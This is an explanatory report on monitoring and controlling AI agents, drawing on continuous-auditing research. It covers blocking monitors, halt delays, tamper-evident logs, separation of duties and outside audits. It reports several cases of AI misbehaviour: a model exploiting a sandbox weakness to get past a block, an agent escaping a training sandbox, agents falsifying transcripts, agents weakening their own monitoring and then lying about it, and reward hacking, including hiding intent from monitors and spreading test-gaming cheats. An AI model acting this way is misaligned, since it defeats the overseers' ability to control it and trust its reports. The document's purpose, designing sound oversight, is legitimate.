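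They tested these interventions on agents in three text-based simulations: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and mixing paints. They ran each method 40 times. The agents received the rules at every step and still broke some of them. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before.

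This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company could rely on any one intervention everywhere. Alamdari and colleagues avoided models so capable that they would rarely break the rules, so the gains may be smaller for the strongest agents.

Prediction also takes a lot of compute, since five continuations of three steps mean fifteen extra model calls for each real step. The continuations contain no new tool results, so the monitor might predict that the agent will order a desk, but not how the agent would react if the supplier offered a discount on three.

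### Blocking in a simulated evacuation

In an October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues measured how much work an agent still completes in simulated missions when a monitor blocks its violations. The monitor first tried each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world. It allowed the real call only if the result was acceptable, so refused calls never changed the simulated world itself.

In the main experiment, a scripted planner had to evacuate an urgent casualty as quickly as possible and deliver the casualty's record. The planner knew the travel times but not the rules on who could receive the record. Across 400 missions, the researchers randomly varied four conditions, including whether the fastest facility was permitted to receive the record and whether the planner could reach any permitted facility.

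| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of them (80.5%), the planner still delivered the record within the rules. The refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. In the other 60 missions, the planner could not reach a permitted facility, so failure was the correct outcome.

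The 77% depends on the conditions the researchers chose and on a planner that did not know the rules, so it does not estimate how often real agents break rules. The recovery rate is probably higher than real agents would achieve, because the script responded sensibly to every refusal. It tried the next facility if the destination was wrong and asked for an authorisation if one was missing. A language model might misread the reason for a refusal, give up, or look for a way round the monitor. The monitor could also read the whole state of the simulated world, while a company's monitor may have no record that the agent even has a browser.

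A smaller experiment replaced the script with Llama 3.2 3B, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Some missions included a planted malicious instruction, and in those the model broke a rule in 6 of 12 missions without blocking and in none of 12 with blocking. With so few missions, the true violation rate with blocking could still be as high as 24%.

Without the malicious instruction, the model broke a rule in only one of 12 missions run without blocking. Yet when blocking was on, the monitor refused 4.6 calls per mission without the instruction, compared with 2.4 with it. Most of the inconvenience therefore occurred in missions that would have caused no harm. The model could replan after these refusals, but in a company each one would add to *B*.

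### From a warning to a halt

A company has several choices between letting an action through and shutting the agent down:

| Response | Effect on the purchasing agent | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It receives a message that names the rule, and can continue | A draft order would exceed the limit |
| Ask for approval | The order waits for a manager | The third desk brings the weekly total to $1,200 |
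| Reduce permissions | It can search catalogues but not place orders | It has split a second purchase this month |
| Pause | It stops but can resume from the same point | It has tried to pay an unfamiliar bank account |
| Halt | The job ends and the agent loses its access | It has forged an approval |

A warning, like any other instruction in a prompt, works only if the agent follows it.

A request for approval holds the order back, but Kaptein and colleagues list several weaknesses. A large group of agents can produce more requests than people can review properly. The steps before the request may already contain a violation. An attacker might also lead an agent to the request through a series of harmless-looking steps. They recommend asking for approval selectively, after software has checked the agent's earlier steps, and showing the reviewer the relevant history. The company must also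 decide what happens if nobody answers, and for the desks, an unanswered request should expire and count as a refusal.

By default, Kekatos and colleagues' monitor blocks definite violations and sends suspected ones to a person for approval. In each military scenario, the monitor classified one of the nine designed attacks as only a suspected violation, because the evidence was a match with a list of words. A person would have had to stop that attack under the default setting, but the strict setting blocked it automatically. The strict setting caused no false alarms in these tests, but a word list would probably cause some in ordinary business correspondence.

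Reducing an agent's permissions lets it continue with harmless work, but it may look for a way around the restriction. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but followed the project's own instructions to post them on GitHub. When the sandbox blocked access to GitHub, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked. If an agent keeps pursuing a goal after several refusals, the monitor should respond more strongly.

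A pause is less disruptive than a halt if the alert turns out to be false, because the agent can carry on where it stopped. Both a pause and a halt can leave work half done. If the agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the order, somebody has to finish the record by hand, and the company should decide beforehand who will do it.

### What an agent can do in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure.

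The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the monitoring system halts a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request if it may not. The delay comes from a cache (a temporary store) used in checking permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

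If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this *failing closed*. It prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but a fault can stop a lot of legitimate work. The purchasing company could make transfers fail closed and let the agent keep writing drafts while the monitor is down.

How much harm an agent could do in 35 seconds depends on the tools it has:

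- If each step takes five seconds, the purchasing agent could place seven orders of just under $1,000 each, or about $7,000 in total. The company could probably cancel most of them.
- If the agent has written a script that places ten orders a second, it could place 350 orders, worth about $350,000.
- A database of a million customer records, at one kilobyte each, takes up about one gigabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could send it out in eight seconds.
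- A bank transfer may need only one call.

The script is a particular problem because it can keep running after the company blocks further output from the model. The company would also have to end the agent's programs and cancel its passwords.

The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules under which the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both periods were used in full, an agent taking one step every five seconds could take 727 steps before it was stopped, only seven of them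 during the 35 seconds.

An actual halt took longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September 2026 and ran for two and a half hours, long enough for 1,800 five-second steps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI announced Control Room after this incident, so the failure doesn't show that the new system is slow, but it is a good reason to test any halt system regularly by stopping harmless jobs without warning and recording when each agent takes its last action.

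A company can also limit the damage by limiting how fast the agent works:

```
largest loss  ≈  actions per hour × loss per action × hours until the agent stops
```

The purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a year, or about five per working hour. If it misbehaved and placed an order every five seconds, and the company took an hour to detect and stop it, it could place 720 orders of up to $1,000 each without approval. Limiting the ordering program to ten orders an hour would reduce the most the agent could spend in that hour from about $720,000 to about $10,000, and would seldom delay normal purchasing. But if the company can't afford to lose even one bank transfer, limiting the number of transfers is not enough, and it has to check each one before the money leaves.

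## How people and agents change when they are monitored

Monitoring can affect behaviour before it raises any alerts, if the people or agents being monitored know about it or learn from its results. Accountants expect it to cause *deterrence*, where people break fewer rules because they think they will get caught, and *distortion*, where people change their work in unintended ways. For example, they may avoid sensible risks that would be awkward to explain, or adjust their work to pass the checks, as when a buyer splits a purchase to stay below an approval limit.

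The simplest account of deterrence is a comparison of costs:

```
break the rule if   gain  >  chance of being caught × penalty
```

Suppose a supplier offers a human buyer a $1,000 bribe, and dismissal would cost the buyer $50,000. If auditors check 1% of orders, the expected loss is at most $500, so the bribe pays. If software tests every order and catches 80% of such bribes, the expected loss is $40,000. But people have consciences and guess their chance of being caught from experience, so only experiments can measure how much continuous auditing deters them.

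### A retracted experiment

*Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on both effects. *The Accounting Review* retracted the paper in 2015, so its results are not evidence for or against either.

Bentley University announced in *Statement from Provost Michael J. Page* that James Hunton, who was a professor there, had acted alone in falsifying data in two papers. Neither paper reported the 2008 experiment. But the investigators found only summary spreadsheets of the kind Hunton shared with co-authors, and no completed questionnaires or other original data, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*.

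The association, which publishes *The Accounting Review*, then retracted 25 of Hunton's articles. It cited the pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to supply the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The association found no evidence that the co-authors had known of the misconduct.

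A follow-up, *Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect* (Hunton, Libby and colleagues, 2010), is no safer to rely on. Retraction Watch reports that its journal retracted it in November 2015 because Hunton had collected those data too. The retraction is easy to miss because a Rotterdam repository's page for the article doesn't mention it. *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature* (Meckfessel and Moehrle, 2017) points out that other papers relied on the retracted findings. It is therefore worth checking the source of any confident claim about how continuous monitoring changes managers' decisions.

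### What internal auditors expect

In *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* (2019), Barr-Pulliam asked 188 practising internal auditors, with about 12 years' experience on average, to read a case about a vice president whose division was about to miss its profit target. The vice president would lose a bonus unless the figures changed. Participants read that the division was audited either continuously by software or every three years by visiting auditors. The case also varied whether the audit department kept its auditing separate from its consulting work, such as developing new software for management.

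The auditors rated how likely the vice president was to adjust the figures, from 1 to 10, and answered whether they would report it:

| | Continuous auditing | Audit every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | 5.32; 73% would report | 7.17; 67% would report |
| Combined roles | 6.38; 66% would report | 7.53; 48% would report |

The auditors clearly expected less manipulation under continuous auditing, but its overall effect on their willingness to report manipulation was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of separating the roles was borderline. When Barr-Pulliam split the results by type of manipulation, both continuous auditing and separate roles made auditors more willing to report a cut in advertising meant to raise profit, but neither made a detectable difference when the vice president had changed an accounting estimate.

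This experiment measured auditors' opinions, and no manager in it had the chance to manipulate anything. Auditors have good reason to know how managers behave, but they may overrate the effect of their own work. The results are therefore better evidence that auditors believe in deterrence than that deterrence occurs.

### Frequent checks that catch little

*When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?* (Gonzalez, 2012) reports two experiments in which participants had repeated chances to profit from fraud. The experiments varied whether audits were continuous or periodic, whether a person or a computer detected the fraud, and whether participants got the findings face to face or by computer.

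Continuous auditing reduced participants' perceived opportunity for fraud more than periodic auditing did when the chance of detection was high, but less when it was low. This is probably because frequent checks give people more practice at judging how well the checks work. If a daily test catches a certain fraud 10% of the time, someone who commits it five days in a row has a 59% chance of not being caught on any of them. Under a yearly audit, the same person would not yet know whether the fraud would be caught.

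Gonzalez found that these perceptions did not carry over into how often participants committed fraud. The experiment used neutral wording that avoided words such as "fraud", and Gonzalez suspected that this had made cheating easier to excuse.

Gonzalez and the supervisor of that thesis, Vicky Hoffman, published a version of it as *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent* (2018). Barr-Pulliam describes two papers by the pair and attributes stronger results to them than the thesis found. In one, managers became more inclined to commit fraud in areas where the auditing tool was a weak deterrent. In the other, fraud was lowest when a computer found the discrepancy and a person delivered the news face to face. The first result should worry a company that announces a new monitor before it works well, but it should be treated with caution because the thesis found no effect on behaviour.

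In a related experiment by Chen, Kelly and Salterio, changing the kind of evidence auditors collected deterred managers more than increasing the amount did, according to Queen's School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*.

### A discount on a coffee machine

*The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees’ Likelihood of Complying* (Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla, 2024) studied how people make choices under audit. The 125 participants, 61 from a German wholesaler and 64 recruited online, acted as store managers. A customer wanted a discount on a coffee machine worth 3,500 euros or dollars, and company policy forbade discounts above 50%.

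The average discount was 22.6% under continuous auditing and 19.5% under traditional auditing, a difference that could easily be chance. Continuous auditing seemed to matter more in a business crisis, when less conscientious participants gave larger discounts under continuous auditing than under traditional auditing (28.6% against 20.8%) and more conscientious participants gave smaller ones (12% against 18%). But Eulerich and colleagues had excluded 79 of their 204 records, many because participants failed questions about the scenario. When the participants who failed these questions were included, the interaction between continuous auditing and the crisis disappeared, as did the three-way interaction with conscientiousness.

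Another problem with the measure is that it mostly compared larger and smaller permitted discounts. No one in the wholesaler's group gave more than 30%, so none of them broke the 50% rule. The wholesaler had used continuous auditing for years, and Eulerich and colleagues write that it had significantly reduced excessive discounts, although some employees still gave them. This may be the most realistic evidence of deterrence here, but they report no figures or comparison group for it.

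There is even less evidence of distortion. Eulerich and colleagues suggest that automated controls may draw people's attention to whatever they think the software checks and away from other important matters. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Without Hunton's papers, accounting research gives reason to expect both effects but includes few solid measurements of either.

### Can anything deter an AI agent?

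An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. An alert about a desk it bought on Monday does not change the underlying model, and the copy of the agent that starts work on Tuesday may have no record of the alert. Weighing the likely penalty against the benefit of breaking a rule might stop a human buyer, but this deterrent has no obvious equivalent for an agent unless the monitor's findings reach it through the text it reads or through training.

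A company could write in the agent's prompt that software checks every order. The agent may ignore this notice, or it may try to deceive the checker, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they tried to falsify their transcripts.

Training has a more lasting effect. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the developer subtracts points whenever a monitor flags a violation, the model will tend to break the rule less in the ways the monitor catches. This resembles deterrence, but the model doesn't need to fear anything or even have a description of the monitor.

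### Training on the monitor's verdicts

The trouble is that the score contains the monitor's verdict and not the norm itself. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 1 point for a quick order, 0.6 for one that waits for approval, and loses 2 points if the monitor flags a violation:

```
obey the rule                                    0.6
break it, with a probability r of being caught   1 − 2r
```

Breaking the rule scores worse than obeying it whenever *r* is above 0.2. A monitor with 80% recall is well above that threshold, but 80% is an average across kinds of violation. If the monitor always catches four common kinds and always misses a fifth, equally common kind, the first four score −1 and the fifth scores 1. Training then discourages the four and encourages the fifth, because the fifth scores better than obeying the rule.

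A monitor's figures can hide a shift toward violations it misses. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 50 times a year and the monitor catches 40. After training, the agent stops committing the kind of violation the monitor catches, but it commits the kind the monitor misses 30 times a year instead of 10. Total violations have fallen from 50 to 30, but the monitor's recall has fallen from 80% to zero, so the absence of alerts wrongly suggests that there are none.

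False alarms can also make an agent too cautious, as accountants worry they do with people. If the canteen's coffee orders keep triggering the split-order test, the agent loses points for each proper order and may learn to ask for approval for every carton of milk.

Experiments provide evidence of the first problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarises work by Baker and colleagues on *reward hacking*, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. A monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect the cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training score and trained hard enough, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. A 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can also develop when training penalises only the final actions, and can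 carry over to new tasks.

Training on violations can still make sense when the test closely matches the rule. For the $1,000 limit, the two are almost the same, so a model that learns to pass the test has mostly learned to obey the rule. The risk that a model learns to pass the test without obeying the rule grows as the match gets worse. It is greatest for norms such as "Act in the customer's interest", which a company can check only with an imperfect judge.

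A company can create a milder form of the same problem without training a model. If its staff reword the agent's prompt until the alerts stop, or choose the version of the agent that raises the fewest, they are also selecting for whatever the monitor misses. The remedy is to keep some checks out of this process. If people review a random 1,000 of the year's 10,000 orders, each with the purchases around it, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30 remaining violations. If those reviews are then used to tune the agent, the company will need a new independent check.

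### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from one another while they work, without any training. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round of work. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

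When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

In later rounds, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, and what they found there made a large difference:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
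|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The third row comes closest to testing deterrence. In that experiment, 96% of agents cheated without the note. News of a teammate's punishment reduced cheating, but more than two thirds of agents still copied the offence. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat.

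Vaid offers two explanations. First, agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. Second, agents can learn how to cheat from the record, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest program could pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code visible, which would explain why catching a cheat does so little to prevent further cheating.

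Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30% after three further rounds if honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

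How agents behave also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A different study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company should therefore test its own agents rather than rely on a ranking of developers.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no task could be completed honestly. In a case at Google DeepMind, nobody planted the first cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the company's account of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to have the other 34 marked as solved. According to tbreak, about 24% of the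 agents acted as whistleblowers, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

How much agents influenced one another in the security incidents of 2026 is less certain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving, as well as prompting others to start.

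For a company with several purchasing agents, the shared order history could work like Vaid's record. If one agent splits an order and both halves go through, other agents will find two completed orders there. A reviewer who marks them as violations the next morning does roughly what the audit note did. This is a reason to hold suspicious orders before they enter the history, even if the company could cancel them later at no cost. After confirming a violation, the company should move the orders to a record that only reviewers can read. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread, but removal would at least take away the example.

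The company should also restart any agent that has seen the violation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

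## Keeping the monitor independent and its records intact

Even an accurate monitor is of little use if the people or agents it checks can change it, for example by altering a rule, raising a threshold, silencing an alert or editing the log. Auditors have long known that people do this, and they call it *management override* when a manager does it.

### Management override

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that managers have a unique ability to commit fraud because they can often manipulate the accounting records. An older version also warns that managers can override controls that otherwise appear to work, and can do so in unpredictable ways.

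Suppose the purchasing manager wants to buy $30,000 of furniture from a cousin's shop, which the company has not approved. On Monday the manager adds the shop to the list of approved suppliers. The agent places the orders, the manager approves them, and on Friday the manager removes the shop from the list. The agent has followed its instructions, and the monitor raises no exception because the shop was on the list when the agent placed each order. An auditor could find the orders by testing them against the restored list, but not if the manager had also edited the order records.

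Auditors cannot predict which control a manager will override, so they make some checks in every audit. According to *Management override*, guidance from the English accountancy body ICAEW, the international standard ISA 240 requires auditors to test journal entries and review accounting estimates for bias, however low they judge the risk. The equivalent for an agent monitor is to check every change to its rules, thresholds, exclusions and judge prompts, including changes by people the company trusts.

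Each change to a monitor's thresholds, like each change to an accounting estimate, may be defensible even when the changes together favour one side. Suppose staff changed the monitor's settings twelve times last year, and eleven of the changes reduced the number of alerts. If increases and reductions were equally likely, at least eleven reductions would occur about one time in 300. This would not prove bad faith, since staff may have spent the year removing false alarms, but an auditor should ask why the changes were made.

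An AI agent that can edit the list of approved suppliers or the file that holds its own trace has the same opportunity to hide a violation as a manager does. It can benefit from doing so even without a personal connection to a supplier.

### When auditors help to build the monitor

Continuous auditing requires someone, often an auditor, to choose the tests before the transactions happen. CFO's *The never ending audit* (2002) described software whose rules came from the company's internal audit group or an outside auditor. Critics objected that this blurred the line between auditing and monitoring. An auditor who chose the $1,000 threshold for the weekly total must later judge whether it was a good choice, and by then managers may depend on the test as one of their own controls.

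The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred accounting firms from doing much of their consulting work for clients they audit. In Barr-Pulliam's experiment, internal auditors seemed somewhat less willing to report manipulation when their department did both auditing and consulting.

Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, in *Lessons for China and other Developing Economies*, argue that continuous assurance may be even more open than an ordinary audit to fraud by managers colluding with compliant auditors. This is plausible because one change they agree on in the software affects every later transaction, whereas in a yearly audit the auditor has to ignore the fraud again each year.

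They had reason to worry about compliant auditors. In December 1999, a random audit of 100 Chinese state-owned companies found that 89 had reported false profits. Earlier audits had given 62 of the 100 a clean opinion. If the audits covered the same accounts, at least 51 of those clean opinions were wrong, because only 11 companies had not reported false profits.

### A black box for the audit

Their remedy was to keep a log of the audit itself, called a "black box" after the flight recorder in an aircraft. *Restoring Auditor Credibility* (2004) describes it most fully. A third party controls the log, and the auditors cannot alter it. Their name for this arrangement was *tertiary monitoring*, because it adds a third layer above management's controls and the auditors' tests.

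The log would record what the auditors did, especially their dealings with management and their choice of tests and models. It could also show who had received each alarm. Alles and colleagues wanted controllers, internal and external auditors and senior managers to acknowledge alarms with an electronic signature, which the system would attach to the transaction. For the three desks, the log might show that an auditor raised the threshold of the weekly-total test from $1,000 to $1,700 on Tuesday, an hour after speaking to the purchasing manager, and that nobody gave a reason.

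The log's main purpose is to deter collusion. Accounting firms already reviewed one another's work, and the log would give the reviewers much better evidence, so an auditor who did a client a favour would run a greater risk of being caught. The log would also help when a company changes its auditors, because the new ones could see why each test exists. Alles and colleagues suggest sending the largest alarms straight to a regulator, and mention that the Italian bank BIPOP gave Italy's central bank facilities for auditing it in real time.

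The log contains only what passes through the system. Don Schulman of PricewaterhouseCoopers Consulting told CFO magazine that a dishonest chief executive could take a transaction out of the system and tell the finance chief to change it. A full record would also be useful evidence in a lawsuit against the auditors, which gives them a reason to have awkward conversations outside the system, where the log wouldn't record them.

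The company and its auditors would pay for a log that mostly benefits investors. *Distributed Ledgers and Secure Multi-Party Computation for Financial Reporting and Auditing* (Cao, Cong and Yang, 2024) uses an economic model to study a related technology, a blockchain shared by several firms. In the model, private incentives can lead too few firms to adopt the blockchain, or lead to partial adoption that favours larger auditors, and a regulator can help to coordinate the firms. This result comes from a model rather than a survey of companies, but it suggests that companies will not necessarily adopt a useful log on their own.

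The third party can also be corrupt or careless, and a fourth layer would have the same weakness. In practice, it is enough if whoever holds the log has different interests from the people recorded in it, and if hiding a violation would require both to cooperate.

### What a protected log can prove

Modern software can protect a log without giving the outsider its contents. The usual method is a *hash chain*. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers both the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

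```
h(1)  =  H( entry 1 )
h(n)  =  H( h(n−1), entry n )
```

The company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every minute. If somebody later edits entry 500, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change, so the chain no longer matches the outsider's copies. The outsider never has to see a supplier's prices or an employee's name.

The chain protects entries only after the company has sent a fingerprint covering them, so someone could still rewrite the last minute of entries. It also can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or reveal a purchase that never reached the log.

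Calculating fingerprints takes very little time, but a complete system for storing and analysing secure entries can be slow. A prototype by Belchior, Vasconcelos and Correia (2020) handled up to about 30 entries a second. The million-action company averages about 12 actions a second over a whole day, but about 35 if its agents do all their work in eight hours, which exceeds the prototype's limit. A log of only the audit would be much smaller, averaging less than one entry a second with 10,094 alerts a day and five entries for each. A company that cannot give every entry the strongest protection could start with changes to the rules, acknowledgements of alerts and decisions to close a case.

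### Separating duties around an agent

Accountants prevent a good deal of fraud by dividing work so that no one person can both commit a violation and hide it. For the purchasing agent, the division could look like this:

| | Orders | Rules and thresholds | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Places them | No access | No access |
| Purchasing manager | Approves them | Can propose a change | Can read it |
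| Monitoring engineer | No access | Makes a change after approval | Can read it |
| Compliance officer | No access | Approves or refuses a change | Can read it |
| Internal auditor | Can read them | Tests changes afterwards | Can read it |
| Outside holder | No access | No access | Keeps the fingerprints |

The program that runs the agent adds entries to the log, and nobody can edit or delete them. The monitor needs only read access to the orders, as at Siemens. The internal auditor does not approve changes to the rules, because the auditor would later have to judge those same changes. A small company may have to give two of these jobs to one person, but it should not let the manager who wants the furniture also decide what the monitor flags.

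A second person has to approve any change to the rules, and another AI agent should not count as one. If a coding agent maintains the monitor and a copy of the same agent reviews its changes, the copy could share the original's misunderstanding and approve a bad change. There also has to be a way to make urgent fixes when no second person is available. If a faulty test is holding up every order at three in the morning, the engineer could make a temporary change alone, provided it expires the next day and the compliance officer is alerted immediately.

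A monitor that has stopped cannot report its own failure, so something else must raise that alert. Every hour, a separate program could submit a harmless, unapproved test order for $1,001 to a dummy supplier and check that an alert reaches a reviewer's queue within five minutes. This tests both detection and delivery, whereas checking only that the monitor is running would not reveal that its alerts were failing to reach reviewers.

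If somebody switches off the monitor just after a test, the company will find out about 65 minutes later. The purchasing agent normally places five or six orders in that time. With a monthly test, it could place more than 800 before the company found out. The test orders should vary in timing and appearance. Otherwise, an agent or a manager could learn to recognize them and let only those orders reach the monitor.

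### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing other work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

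OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly without aiming to escape oversight, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Two cases can't show how common the behaviour is without a count of comparable tasks, and both come from a company that was looking for it. Other companies may have had similar cases and not noticed.

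The explanation helps predict when it will happen again. An over-persistent agent will weaken a monitor that gets in the way of its work, whatever the work is. An agent that wants to avoid detection will weaken the monitor when it has something to hide, which is when the company most needs the monitor. But the same access control would stop both. OpenAI is working to make its monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it.

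An instruction such as "never change the monitoring" would be weak protection, because these agents had already considered the safeguards and found reasons to bypass them. It is safer to keep the monitor's settings where the agent has no write access, and to accept changes only from a named person's own account, as with the approval for the chairs.

### Monitors that use the same model as the agent

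If a company uses the same language model both to make purchases and to judge them, the two copies are likely to have the same blind spots. The company may still be tempted to do this because the model is already under contract and, if it is the most capable one available, may also be the best at understanding a long trace.

An agent can break a rule because it lost track of something, such as an order it placed on Monday, or because it misread the rule. A fresh copy of the model may well catch the forgotten order. But if the model misreads the split-purchase rule as never covering desks for two offices, the copy that judges the orders will probably misread it the same way.

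Assume that a same-model monitor catches 90% of the slips and 20% of the misreadings, while a weaker model from another developer catches 70% of both. Which one is better depends on why the agent breaks rules:

| The agent's 50 violations | Caught by the same model | Caught by the weaker, different model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 slips, 5 misreadings | about 42 | 35 |
| 20 slips, 30 misreadings | 24 | 35 |

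With 20 slips and 30 misreadings, running both monitors would catch about 42 of the violations if their misses were independent, though it would also raise more false alarms. The misses would not be fully independent, because models from different developers share much of their training text. Ordinary code differs more from a model than another model does, because a program can compute a weekly total without depending on how any model classifies split purchases.

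These blind spots also distort the company's measurements. If the staff plant violations that resemble slips, they will measure a recall of 90% for the same-model monitor, when its recall on the agent's real violations may be 48%. They should therefore include in the test real violations by the agent that were found without the monitor, for example in a random check of unflagged orders.

The agent and the monitor are also both vulnerable to hostile text. If hidden instructions on a supplier's web page lead the agent to buy there, they may also mislead the monitor. The company could give the monitor the orders, requests and approvals but not the web pages. The monitor would then probably miss more violations, since extra context helped Anthropic's monitor catch more attacks.

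The model might also deliberately approve its own violations, which would be more serious. The company can look for signs of this by showing the monitor identical violations, labelled in some trials as the work of its own model and in others as that of a different one. If the monitor excuses violations more often when they are attributed to its own model, the company has a good reason to replace it. Equal treatment is only weak evidence of impartiality, because a capable model might recognise the test.

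### Outside auditors for AI developers

All of these protections can fail if the company's leaders want them to. The leaders can dismiss the compliance officer, and they pay for the outside log. Investors have the same problem with a company's accounts, so they rely on auditors from another firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the developers of the most capable AI systems. Outside experts would get secure access to confidential information, check each developer's claims about safety and security, and assess its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover systems that a developer uses only internally, as well as its public products. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test or assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the demand for such audits, but they also propose strict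 rules for the auditors.

They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend three rhythms of work:

- periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture;
- reviews after a major event, such as a new release or a serious incident;
- continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's settings.

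Each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when any of them becomes false. An auditor of the purchasing company might conclude that the monitor covers every purchase, assuming the agent can pay only through the ordering program. If the IT department then gives the agent a browser and a stored card, an automatic check has to detect the new tool so that the finding lapses that day instead of standing until the next yearly report.

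Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so management override remains possible under any audit a developer can buy today.

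To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want researchers to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they judge.

They also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors who break the rules, according to its *Furthering Our Special Relationship*. It is close to the third party that Alles and colleagues wanted, but an inspector who visits occasionally sees less than one who holds a continuous log.

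Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX reached an agreement with the White House in December 2026 on monitoring model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to do this monitoring. They also agreed to announce by then how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

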